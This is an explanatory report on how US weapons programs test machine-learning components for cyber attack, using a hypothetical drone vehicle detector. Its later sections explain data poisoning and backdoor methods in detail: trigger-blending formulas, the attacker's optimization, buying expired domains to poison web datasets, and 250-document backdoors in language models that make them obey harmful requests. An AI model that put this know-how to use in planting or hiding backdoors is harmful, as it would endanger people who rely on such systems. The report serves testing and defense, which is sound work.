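# The attack surface of machine-learning components in weapons cybersecurity testing

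## How US weapons are tested for cyber attack and how a machine-learning component is made

In weapons cybersecurity testing, testers attack a weapon's computers, software and networks under agreed rules so that its owners can find weak points before an enemy does. Aircraft, ships and missiles run on software and exchange data with other systems, and each exchange gives an attacker a possible way in. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put in data or commands, take data out, or alter what the system depends on.

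Some weapons now carry machine-learning components, such as software that picks out vehicles in a drone's video. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, but a machine-learning component gets its behavior from being fitted to thousands or millions of examples. An attacker can reach the component through the people and computers that prepared those examples, sometimes years before the weapon exists. The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, tests these weapons through much the same organizations and stages as other weapons.

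### Who tests

A program office, a government team led by a program manager, hires a contractor to design and build a weapon. The Department of War manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), in force since 25 February 2026, requires the program manager to write cyber testing into the contract, fund it, and set up a cyber working group before the first request for proposals goes out. The contractor tests its own product, and government staff must at least observe.

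Government developmental testers, who must be independent of the developers, look for faults while the design can still change, in a cycle of test, fix and retest. When the contractor delivers a product, they recommend that the program manager accept it or send it back. Before a test attack, they may search the system for malicious code or traces of an earlier break-in, which the Department of War calls compromise hunting. Much of this testing happens on closed test ranges, where the team needs neither a security authorization nor certification as a red team. The working group brings in specialists in artificial intelligence "as appropriate", so their presence depends on the program.

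Each military service also has an operational test agency, separate from the program office, that tests whether ordinary troops can do their job with the weapon under realistic conditions. The Navy's agency is the Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR). Its testers use its *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), which has gone through four versions since May 2020.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is known as DOT&E, oversees the military services' test agencies. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in the field or in trials, and the director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The services run most tests themselves. DOT&E keeps a list of the programs it oversees, reviews their test plans, and reports on the results.

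### The cooperative and adversarial assessments

For more than a decade, operational cyber testing has had two stages, a search for vulnerabilities followed by an attack on a working unit. DOT&E asked for both in its memo *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014). The current rules are in the Department of Defense manual *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (December 2024), which cancelled a 2018 memo with the same title as the 2014 one. In January 2025, DOT&E added interim working-level guidance, the *Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook*.

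The cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, or cooperative assessment, comes first. The program gives the testers its network diagrams, configurations and user accounts, and its engineers answer questions. The testers scan the software, check passwords and ports, look at the maintenance equipment that plugs into the weapon, and try to exploit what they find. The aim is to list as many weaknesses as the schedule allows, and secrecy would waste time. Under the 2014 procedures, the testers also had to consider how each weakness would affect the unit's ability to protect its data, detect an intruder, react and restore the system in operation. The agency could combine this stage with developmental testing if the setting was realistic and DOT&E approved beforehand. It was also supposed to share its findings so that the program could repair faults.

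In the adversarial assessment, a unit carries out a mission with the weapon as it would in war, with network defenders on duty, while a cyber red team tries to stop it. A red team is a government team certified to act as an enemy attacker on live defense networks, and it imitates methods that intelligence agencies attribute to real adversaries. The testers record whether the red team got in, when the defenders noticed, what the intrusion did to the mission and how the unit recovered. If safety or law prevents the red team from carrying out a step, the people running the test may issue a white card, an agreed assumption that the step succeeded, and continue the test from there.

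The Department of Defense's 2024 manual calls for repeating cooperative testing for successive acquisition decisions, but whether adversarial testing is repeated depends on the program's acquisition pathway. On some pathways, a changed weapon may therefore get a new search for vulnerabilities without a new red-team attack. This matters for machine learning because a model can be updated long after the last full test.

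No replacement for the interim guidebook appears to have been made public by early October 2026. The February 2026 manual covers developmental testing and leaves the requirement for operational testing in place, so it does not replace the guidebook. A replacement may still exist with restricted circulation, and the lack of a public version is weaker evidence against one than it used to be, because DOT&E has restricted access to other documents. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that DOT&E has put its collection of annual reports, including ones that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a department-issued access card. A defense official said the reports were removed over concern that foreign adversaries could use artificial intelligence to build profiles of US vulnerabilities from them.

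### What the testing office can staff after 2025

In a memo of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office (DOT&E) cut to 15 military staff and 30 civilian positions, at most one of them a senior executive. He cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-statutory work.

The sources agree that the order cut the office's civilian staff to 30, but they give different figures for its earlier size, partly because they count different things. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorized civilian positions before the order, citing an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Yet the rows of the staffing table in that audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), add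 up to 89 for May 2025. CBS News reported 118 civilian employees, and Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 82 civilians in post. The office has since regained some of the lost positions, and GAO's table shows 45 authorized in January 2026.

The distribution of those 45 positions matters more for cyber testing than the total, because reviewing a red-team plan for a weapon component such as a missile seeker requires knowledge of both cyber testing and the weapon. The Cyber Assessment Program fell from 10 positions to 5, then recovered to 9. The four groups that cover air, naval, land and space weapons fell from 62 positions to 17 and had recovered only to 28 by January 2026. On paper, the office has regained nearly all its cyber positions but has fewer than half of its positions for staff who know a given class of weapon.

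Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that supplied technical analysts and managed the raw test data. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) and other members of Congress point out that DOT&E's action officers, who each follow particular programs, worked for about two months without access to that central store of data. Some officers said they had taken on programs in areas where they lacked expertise. The letter comes from critics, but it relies on GAO's audit for these points.

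The oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO found that some programs had finished testing and others had ended or merged, so staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. A program off the list can still get cyber testing from its own service, but without DOT&E's outside check on the plan. In February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 rapid-prototyping and rapid-fielding efforts, according to Military Times. GAO warned of a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify any weapon that had done so.

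### From sensor image to fielded model

When a weapon contains a learned model, these testers receive the finished model after many steps of work, most of which happened elsewhere. A hypothetical example is a model that finds armored vehicles in infrared video from a drone. The division of work described here is common, but contracts can divide it differently.

Military units and intelligence agencies collect the images on operational flights and at test ranges where crews drive captured or borrowed vehicles past the camera. A government repository usually holds the originals. Developers may add simulated images of vehicles that have rarely been photographed.

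The images then go to labellers, often employees of a specialist subcontractor to the model's developer. A labeller draws a box around each vehicle and picks a name for it from a fixed list, and a second person may check a sample. The result is a set of images, each paired with its correct answer. The developer sets some pairs aside to check progress. Government testers should hold an independent test dataset that the developer never sees.

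Training takes place on the developer's own computers or on rented cloud machines, and it often starts from a general image model that some other organization trained on public photographs. A model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write x for an image, y for its label, θ for the whole set of parameters, and f(x; θ) for the model's answer. A loss function L measures how wrong an answer is. Over n labelled images, training searches for the parameters that make the average error small:

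minimize over θ: (1/n) × [ L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

The computer measures the model's error on a batch of images, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers choose the model's general layout, its starting values and the training settings. The model learns what to treat as a tank from the images and labels, rather than from a rule someone wrote.

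The developer saves the parameters and the information needed to run them in one or more files, called a model artifact. A model registry stores successive versions of the artifact and records which one is approved for use. The registry may belong to the developer or to a software factory, the people and tools that build and check a program's releases. Engineers then convert the artifact to fit the drone's small processor, commonly by storing each parameter with less precision. The contractor that integrates the weapon packages the converted files into a software release, which maintenance crews load onto the drone.

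The model's parameters normally stay fixed in flight. The model processes each video frame and outputs boxes with names and confidence scores, which appear on an operator's screen or pass to another part of the weapon. The unit may record the video and send it back, where new images, such as those of a vehicle in snow, are labelled and used to retrain the model. When this process is automated, it is called a retraining pipeline. The operating unit, the government repository, the labelling firm and the developer all contribute to the next version.

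### Poisoning, backdoors, evasion and extraction

Poisoning means altering training data, labels or model parameters so that the trained model misbehaves. In the formula above, the attacker changes some of the x's and y's, or edits θ directly in the stored file. Crude poisoning lowers overall accuracy, which an ordinary test may catch.

A backdoor is hidden behavior that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. A common way to plant one is to poison the training data, for example by adding images in which tanks with a certain painted mark are labeled "truck". The model can then do well on every normal test image and still misidentify a tank with that mark.

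In an evasion attack, the attacker alters what reaches the camera, for example with a paint pattern or a heat source, so that a finished model makes an error. The attacker does not change the model and needs no access to the developer's computers. Evasion is the attack closest to traditional camouflage.

Model extraction means copying a model or its behavior by sending it many inputs and recording the outputs. With a good copy, an enemy can privately test ways to evade the model until one works. An enemy who captures the weapon may be able to read the model directly from its memory instead.

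### Inspecting code and inspecting a model

If a programmer had written the vehicle finder by hand, the code would contain a line that compares, for example, the length of a hot shape with a threshold. A reviewer could find that line, see what it does and ask why it is there. A malicious exception for one painted mark would need its own instructions, and a reviewer could find those in the delivered software too, although reviewers do miss such things and many suppliers deliver only compiled code, which is slow to analyze.

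The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also distinguishes hand-written artificial intelligence from learned models. The Department treats the hand-written kind as "just software" that can be tested with standard methods. It warns that a learned model's parameters generally have no straightforward interpretation, and a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them. Testers can read every parameter without learning how the model will respond to a marked tank, for example.

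Testers can and do run the model. But the Department of Defense considers comprehensive testing no longer feasible for many such components, partly because small changes in input can change the output and partly because the output depends in complex ways on the training data. A tester running the model would find the painted-mark backdoor only by happening to try an input that contained the mark. It would be quicker to search the training set for tanks labelled as trucks, but the drone carries only the model's parameters, and the training set remains with the developer and the labelling firm.

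## How attack-surface analysis works and what has to be added for learned models

Before testers attack a weapon, they use attack-surface analysis to work out where an enemy could get at it. Engineers developed the method for ordinary software, where most of what an attacker wants is on the machine itself, and it still works best there. For the vehicle-finding drone, a search that covered only the aircraft would miss the image repository, the labelling firm and the developer's computers.

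### Methods, channels and stored data

Michael Howard, a security engineer at Microsoft, informally introduced the idea of an attack surface for Windows. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, then developed a way to measure it. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) starts from what an attacker does: connect to a program, call parts of its code, and pass data in or take data out.

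They therefore list three sets of resources. M is the set of methods, the pieces of code that receive data from outside the program or send it out. C is the set of channels, the connections the program opens, such as a network port. I is the set of untrusted data items, such as files that the program reads or writes and that an attacker might also reach.

A plain count would treat code with full control of the machine as equal to code that can do very little. The researchers instead weight each resource r by the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort of getting access to it:

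w(r) = damage potential of r / effort to reach r

attack surface = ( sum of w over M, sum of w over C, sum of w over I )

They judge a method's damage potential by its privileges on the machine, a channel's by its protocol, and a data item's by its type. The effort of an attack depends on the access rights the attacker would need.

One of the programs they measured was Wu-FTPD, which lets people copy files to and from a server. They gave code with full control of the machine a damage value of 5, and code with an ordinary user's rights a value of 3. For effort, they gave 3 to anything behind a user login and 1 to anything open to guests or strangers. Counting every point where data could enter or leave the code gives:

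- full control, open to strangers: 39 × 5/1 = 195
- full control, behind a login: 11 × 5/3 = 18.33
- ordinary rights, open to guests: 55 × 3/1 = 165
- ordinary rights, behind a login: 14 × 3/3 = 14

The method total is 392.33, and half of it comes from the 39 points where a stranger can reach code with full control. The program opens one channel, which anyone can use, so the channel total is 1. The file total is 17.6, from 23 files that need administrator rights (1/5 each), 12 that need a user login (1/3 each) and 9 open to everyone (1 each). Together, these totals give an attack surface of (392.33, 1, 17.6).

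The analyst chooses the weights by judgment, and the choice can change which program has the larger total. Wu-FTPD has a larger method total than a rival program, ProFTPD, if the analyst spaces the privilege values closely and the access values widely (444.6 against 349.7). With widely spaced privilege values and closer access values, ProFTPD's total is larger (1,785.3 against 1,672.1). The researchers recommend medium spacing for privileges, and they intend the metric only for comparing similar programs. A high total means that an attacker could probably exploit whatever flaws a program has with less effort and more damage, not that the program has many flaws.

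### Why poisoning doesn't fit

The analyst uses the metric to score one running program at a time, in one environment, for possible damage to that program. The environment can include an attacker, other programs and shared storage. Manadhata and colleagues started each server in its default configuration and observed which channels it opened and which files it read.

A poisoning attack takes place across several computers and over a long period. An attacker puts an altered image into a repository or onto a labelling firm's server. Months later, a training run on another computer uses the image, which slightly changes the model's parameters. The harm comes perhaps two years after that, when a drone using the model overlooks a tank.

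If an analyst scored the drone with Wu-FTPD's weights, the model artifact would count as one stored file. If only an administrator could change it, it would add 1/5 to the file total, the same as a maintenance log with the same permissions. The training images would add nothing, because the drone never reads them. If the analyst scored the training computer instead, the images would count, but only for the damage they could do to that computer. An image of a tank labelled as a truck does the computer no damage, and the training run finishes normally.

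Evasion also poses a problem for how the analysis weights entry points. The camera would be on the list, but its weight would come from the privileges of the code that reads the video. That makes sense if the attacker takes over the code and inherits its privileges. But someone who paints a pattern on a tank can make the drone miss it without taking over the code, which still runs as its programmers intended.

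Model extraction fits better, because the model's answers leave through ordinary exit points. However, the researchers exclude side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from, for example, a chip's power use. An enemy could try such an attack on a captured drone.

An analyst can still use the method on a learned model by scoring every computer in the chain. The analyst must then add the links between those computers and judge the harm to the weapon rather than to the machine where the data came in.

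### How a defense program maps its attack surface

The Department of War's February 2026 cyber manual requires a program to draw a diagram but not to compute a score. The manual takes its definition of an attack surface from the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That definition covers the boundary of a system or an environment, so it can include the places where people build the weapon.

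The program's cyber working group has to:

1. Collect the system's designs and requirements, and documents on how the contractor, its suppliers and the operating unit work.
2. Look for every form of communication, network connection, software, hardware, supply chain and human interaction, with the help of a table of examples.
3. Record weaknesses that could affect the weapon's performance, and draw the attack-surface diagram.
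4. Use the diagram in a mission-based cyber risk assessment, a war game in which attackers, defenders, operators and design engineers talk through possible attacks and their effects on a mission.
5. Set test priorities from the results, and repeat the work as the design, the mission or the threat changes.

DoD lists six planning activities that programs repeat. One is characterizing the attack surface, and another is the risk assessment, which draws on the results of the other five.

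The diagram has to connect missions and essential functions with components, communication paths, possible insiders, attack paths and built-in dependencies. A labelling firm belongs on it, since the working group has to look at both suppliers and people. But the definition doesn't require dates. Lines to the drone from the labelling firm and from the radio would look alike, although an attack through the radio could take effect in seconds and one through the labels might take years.

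The group must also identify the equipment and software that the weapon needs to function, including any outside the Department's networks. The developer's training computers are hard to classify because the drone could not have been built without them but would keep flying if someone switched them off.

### The entry for artificial intelligence

One of the twelve entries in the table of examples covers artificial intelligence and big-data applications. For these, testers are to consider poisoning of training data and model parameters, "susceptibility of altered analytics and other attacks", and model extraction. The Department of War doesn't define "altered analytics". The entry doesn't mention evasion, which presumably falls under "other attacks".

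Ten of the twelve entries require testers to evaluate, characterize, identify or validate something. The other two, for artificial intelligence and commercial cloud services, list only things to consider. A program could probably satisfy the artificial-intelligence entry with a paragraph in a planning document. The rest of the procedure is stricter, because it requires the group to document the weaknesses it finds and plan tests of the risk assessment's findings. These requirements cover a weakness only after someone in the group has thought of it.

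Several other entries cover parts of the route by which a model is made:

- **Software factories.** Testers evaluate the tools and processes of the development pipeline and the security of the development environment, if possible before anyone produces code there. The government tests the factories it owns, and contractors test theirs.
- **Supply chain.** Testers trace where software, code libraries, firmware and hardware came from, using bills of materials.
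- **Commercial cloud.** Testers consider the hosting equipment, its connections to government networks and the terms of the service agreement.
- **Defense industrial base.** Testers assess the risk that someone steals data about the weapon from its contractors.

The drone's training run could come under all of these, for example if a contractor's software factory rents cloud machines and starts from another organization's image model. Specialists could complete each entry competently and still miss a poisoned image. The software-factory team might find that the pipeline is secure, but a secure pipeline would still deliver poisoned images. The supply-chain team would work from a bill of materials, which the manual defines as a list of hardware, firmware and software components, without mentioning datasets or labels. The artificial-intelligence specialist would consider poisoning, but nothing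 in that entry directs anyone to the labelling firm.

The Department also describes 26 types of cyber test, none of them specific to learned models. The closest is threat hunting, in which testers search software and development pipelines for threats that are already inside. The Department says plans for threat hunting should allow time for automated fuzzing "to deliver hidden triggers". Fuzzing means feeding a system large numbers of unexpected inputs, and it is less promising for an image model than for ordinary code. If a trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, each either hot or cold, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰. Testers wouldn't need an exact match, because a practical trigger would have to work from several distances and angles, but random inputs alone would still be a poor way to find it. Testers could do much better if they knew what kind of mark to look for.

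### Data, model and sensing

Operational testers have more specific instructions. DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual in force since 9 December 2024, requires live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Testers must also consider the larger attack surface created by the data, model and sensing capabilities of the system's "learning and inference components". Inference here means running the trained model.

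Including the learning components adds the training process to the attack surface, which a test of the aircraft alone would miss, and including sensing adds anything an enemy places in front of the camera. Some of the wording is also stronger than in the 2026 cyber manual because the tests "must include" these attacks, though testers only have to "consider" the wider surface.

These instructions are in the manual's part on live-fire testing, which began as firing weapons at vehicles and aircraft to see what survived and now also covers cyber attack. A program that is required to do only operational testing may not be bound by that part. It must still account for malicious data poisoning in its test plan, because DoD requires that of both operational and live-fire plans.

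The manual defines some attacks better than others. Its definition of poisoning covers manipulation of validation and test data as well as training data. But it defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data using artificial intelligence, which is an ordinary use of the technology. A tester who followed that definition literally would never try to copy the model. The manual's definition of interrogation, querying a system to obtain information, is closer to model extraction.

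Program managers must also give test agencies access to the training data. A tester could then search it for tanks labelled as trucks, which is impossible with only the drone. But a tester who reads the data without attacking the computers that hold it wouldn't learn how easily an outsider could change the next version of the dataset.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with correct answers, and DoD considers this the most mature area for such testing. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and generative AI, until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers the drone's vehicle finder. If the same drone had learned its evasive maneuvers by reinforcement learning, or used a language model to write reports for its operator, the manual's detailed instructions would not apply to those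 parts, but general cyber testing still would. The entry in the 2026 cyber manual has no such exclusion, but it lists only three things to consider, which is little guidance for testing a language model.

### More detailed lists of attacks

Working groups that want more detail can consult two public catalogues. The Department of War's cyber manual doesn't list either as a reference, but programs may still use them.

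MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the steps attackers take against AI systems. Like MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary hacking techniques, it runs from early preparation to final harm. An attacker might publish a poisoned dataset for others to download, compromise a supplier of data or models, build a substitute model to practice on, or alter the physical scene in front of a sensor. Much of this happens before the attacker touches the target system, so the catalogue is useful for identifying steps that a test of the finished weapon leaves out.

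The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts them by the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, and by whether they happen during training or after deployment. For models that classify or predict, it divides poisoning into attacks that degrade the model's overall performance, attacks on particular inputs, backdoors, and direct changes to the model's parameters. It treats control of the training data, the labels, the model and the source code as separate abilities.

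An attacker who controls the drone's training images needs a different attack from one who controls their labels. Someone at the repository may be able to alter an image but not the label another person will give it, while a labeller can change the label but perhaps not the image. A check that catches one attack may miss the other. The cyber manual's phrase "training and model parameter data poisoning" covers both without separating them.

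Both catalogues include attacks on generative AI, which the 2024 test manual leaves out. Neither was written to show who owns each computer in a weapon's supply chain or who may legally attack it, so a working group has to add that information.

### The planned appendix on AI

The Defense Department has planned its own guidance on the subject. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Department information center for cybersecurity, list the appendices to the Department's guidebook on cyber developmental test and evaluation (DT&E). Appendix E covers attack-surface characterization, F the supply chain for information and communications technology, and H commercial cloud. Appendix M, titled "Cyber DT&E for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems", was to appear separately online and carries the note "AUGUST".

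It is unclear whether Appendix M was published, in August 2025 or later, and the slides give only its title. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems is a separate document, published months before the slides. The plan for Appendix M suggests that the Department saw a need for more than three considerations. Without a copy, nobody outside the Department can tell whether the appendix covers training data and labelling firms or only the finished model.

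### An inventory for the drone's model

Without waiting for the appendix, a working group can list every component that affects the model and record who can change it, when a change would do harm, and who owns the component. The table below does this for the hypothetical drone.

| Component | Who can change it | When harm appears | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived infrared images | Crews who record and upload them; repository staff | In flight, after the next training run | Government |
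| Simulated images | Engineers at the simulation supplier | In flight, after the next training run | Developer or its supplier |
| Labels and labelling instructions | Labellers, supervisors, administrators of the labelling software | In flight, after the next training run | Government or developer owns the labels; the labelling firm owns the computers |
| General image model used as a starting point | Its publisher; people whose public photographs the publisher collected | In flight, after the developer trains from it | Outside organization |
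| Training code and computers | Developer's engineers, authors of code libraries, cloud administrators | In flight, after the next training run | Developer, outside authors and cloud company |
| Model artifact and registry | Engineers and automated jobs with permission to publish | In flight, after crews load the altered version | Developer or owner of the software factory |
| Converted model and release package | Engineers at the integrating contractor | In flight, after crews load the release | Integrating contractor, then the military |
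| Independent test dataset and evaluation harness | Government testers; suppliers of their data and software | When a bad model passes its test, and later in flight | Government |
| Equipment that loads the software | Maintenance crews and depot staff | On the next flight | Military |
| Model running on the drone | Anyone who gains administrator control of its computer | On the same flight | Military |
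| Scene in front of the camera | Anyone who can paint, heat, cover or move an object there | Within seconds | Often the enemy |
| Video returned for retraining | Anyone who can stage a scene; unit staff who choose and upload the video | In flight, after the next retraining | Military, then the repository |

Only two of the twelve rows, the running model and the scene, cover attacks that cause harm on the same flight. A red team with two weeks and a working drone can try those attacks from start to finish, and it can probably try attacks on the loading equipment too. Six of the other rows depend on a training run. To test one of those attacks fully, testers would have to poison a copy of the data, train a new model and load it onto a drone, and the program would have to budget for the time and the computers.

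People without an account on any of the system's computers can also change a learned component. An enemy unit that parks a painted tank under a drone puts data into the system without breaking into anything. At first this is only evasion, and the model misses the tank. But if the drone records the scene and sends it home, and a labeller is also fooled and marks the tank as a truck, the next version of the model would learn the mistake from its own side's data.

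## Poisoning of training data in shared defense repositories

The archived images are the part of the drone's supply chain that other weapons are most likely to share. The developer of a missile seeker may use the same infrared pictures of tanks as the developer of the drone's vehicle finder, and an attacker who alters those pictures could affect both weapons. The practicality of this attack depends largely on how many pictures the attacker has to alter. In published experiments on images, that number ranges from 1,000 pictures among about 400 million to two-fifths of a small set of vehicle photographs.

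### How altered images change a model

To make the drone mistake marked tanks for trucks, an attacker copies some images of tanks, pastes the mark into them and labels them "truck". In *DETOUR* (2026), a study of backdoors in object detectors, researchers write the pasting step as:

x′ = x × (1 − m) + t × m

Here x is the original image, t is a picture of the mark, and m is a mask with one value per pixel. A value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, 1 replaces it with the mark, and values in between make the mark partly transparent. At m = 0.8, a pixel of brightness 50 under a mark of brightness 200 becomes 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200 = 170.

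The developer then trains on these images along with all the others. The model learns from the ordinary images that a long hull and a gun barrel indicate a tank, so at first it classifies the marked tanks as tanks too. Because those images are labeled "truck", the loss function counts each of these classifications as a large error. Training could reduce that error by making the model more likely to classify every tank as a truck, but this would create new errors on thousands of ordinary tanks. Treating the mark as strong evidence for "truck" reduces the error on the altered images and adds almost none on the rest, so training shifts the parameters in that direction.

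A few images can do this because training responds most to the examples that the model gets most wrong. With the usual loss for classifiers, an image's pull on the model's output scores is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the image's label. For example, a batch late in training might contain 63 ordinary images and one marked tank labeled "truck". If the model assigns 99% probability to each ordinary image's label, their pulls add up to at most 63 × 0.01 = 0.63. If it assigns 1% to "truck" for the marked tank, that image has a pull of 0.99 and can outweigh the other 63 combined.

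### The attacker's problem in two levels

The attacker doesn't set the parameters directly. The attacker picks the altered examples, and the developer's training run turns them into parameters, so one optimization sits inside another. Write P for the set of altered examples, k for the largest number the attacker can slip in, and A for the attacker's own measure of failure:

attacker: choose P, with at most k examples, to minimize A(θ*(P))

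developer: θ*(P) = the θ that minimizes the average of L(f(x; θ), y) over the clean examples and P

For the painted mark, A would be the model's average error on marked tanks when the attacker counts "truck" as the right answer. A careful attacker adds a term for performance on ordinary images so the model still passes its tests.

Solving this exactly is rarely practical, because checking one candidate P means training a whole model, and an outsider may not know the developer's settings. Attackers instead add a fixed mark and change the labels without optimizing anything, or optimize P on a substitute model and hope that the result carries over to the developer's model.

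What the attacker puts into A determines the kind of attack. An attacker who wants to lower general accuracy makes A reward errors on ordinary images. These attacks are the easiest to notice. A National Academies committee advising the Air Force expects developmental tests on held-out data to reveal them if performance falls below the requirement (*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, 2023).

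An attack on chosen inputs targets one picture or object, such as a command vehicle the attacker has photographed. The vehicle needs no added mark, because training has already tied its appearance to the wrong answer. The attack protects only that vehicle, whereas a backdoor protects any vehicle that carries the trigger.

An attacker can pursue any of these goals while leaving every label correct. *Mirage* (2026) demonstrates this on a detector that uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The attacker adds a limited number of samples in which a chosen object carries a patch, but does not change labels or bounding boxes and does not control training. The trained detector then assigns the attacker's chosen class to an object carrying the patch.

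The equivalent attack on the drone would put the mark on real trucks labeled "truck", let the model learn the mark as a sign of a truck, and then paint it on tanks. These examples change the model's parameters less because it would have recognized most of the trucks anyway, so attackers usually have to compensate with a specially designed mark. But a reviewer who compares the images with their labels finds nothing wrong.

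An object detector, which draws boxes around the objects it identifies, can also fail in more ways than a model that only labels whole images. *ODPure* (2026), a study of defenses for object detectors, distinguishes backdoors that mislabel an object, backdoors that make it disappear, and backdoors that create a box where there is no object. On a drone, the third kind could cause an operator or a weapon to target a tank that doesn't exist.

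### Backdoors in road signs and web images

In 2017, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University published *BadNets*, the paper that made backdoors a research subject. They trained a classifier of US road signs to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a sticker on it. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the network for another task, and the trigger reduced accuracy by 25% on average. The attacker in their scenario supplied the whole trained network, so for the drone the result applies more to the general image model that the developer starts from than to a shared archive.

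In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider could get altered images into a dataset. They studied datasets such as LAION-400M, a list of about 408 million web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the addresses belong to expired internet domains, which anyone can buy and use to serve a different picture under the old caption.

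The researchers found that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000. They bought several domains per dataset and served only error pages from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

To measure the effect, they swapped pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it:

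- **Altered images:** 1,000, with the captions left alone
- **Share of the dataset:** 1,000 ÷ 408,000,000, or about 0.00025%
- **Effect:** the model gave the targeted picture the attacker's label in 60% of attempts

The team trained in batches of 3,072 images, so one pass through the data took about 133,000 batches. Fewer than one batch in a hundred would have contained an altered picture, but the team made 32 passes, so the model trained on each altered picture 32 times. The team also used the same number of altered pictures to make an image filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe, and this attack worked more than 90% of the time.

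A military archive that stores its own files has no expired domains for an attacker to buy, so this attack does not work against it. The attack could still work against the general image model if the publisher trained that model on web pictures. Carlini and colleagues targeted single pictures, whereas a drone sees a tank from many angles and distances. Their most useful result for a government repository is that the attacker never needed to change a caption. Someone who can replace image files after labelling doesn't need to change the labels either, because each replacement keeps the label that a person gave to the original picture.

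### A fixed number of documents

Before October 2025, researchers usually described poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This made large models seem safer, because an attacker would have to plant a lot of material to poison even 0.1% of a huge dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether the percentage was the right measure.

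Researchers trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for the larger models. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text and trained each setup from three random starts, for a total of 72 models.

Training on 100 poisoned documents did not create a working backdoor, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The effect was about the same across model sizes, even though the poisoned share of the training text fell by a factor of more than 20, from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest.

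The pattern held when the team fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Further training on clean text slowly and unevenly weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. The researchers didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that commercial models go through.

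None of this involved images. If a similar rule held for vehicle detectors, enlarging the archive would not make it safer, and 250 altered images would be 0.125% of a set of 200,000. Nobody has shown that 250 is the right number for infrared images, and the number probably depends on how conspicuous the trigger is and how many angles it has to work from.

### Military vehicles

The published experiment closest to the drone case had less alarming results. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organization, collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They poisoned the training portion by blending a colorful patch into the top left corner of some images and changing those images' labels to "military truck". They then fine-tuned two widely used detectors on the poisoned data. The table gives the range of results over nine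 patch sizes. F1 combines missed and false detections into one score, where 100% is perfect, and attack success is the share of patched test samples that the model classified as trucks.

| Detector | Training images altered | F1 on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | 94.2% | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0% | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1% | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | none | 94.9% | – |
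| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2% | 5.2–10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1% | 17.3–39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7% | 37.1–49.5% |

The attack succeeded on half of its targets only when it also ruined the detector, which any acceptance test would reveal. The success figures also overstate the patch's effect, because in many cases the detectors labeled clean images as trucks about as often as patched ones. Much of the measured success was therefore general misclassification caused by bad labels. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that an adversary could find the right settings unnoticed, but they still consider the risk worth avoiding.

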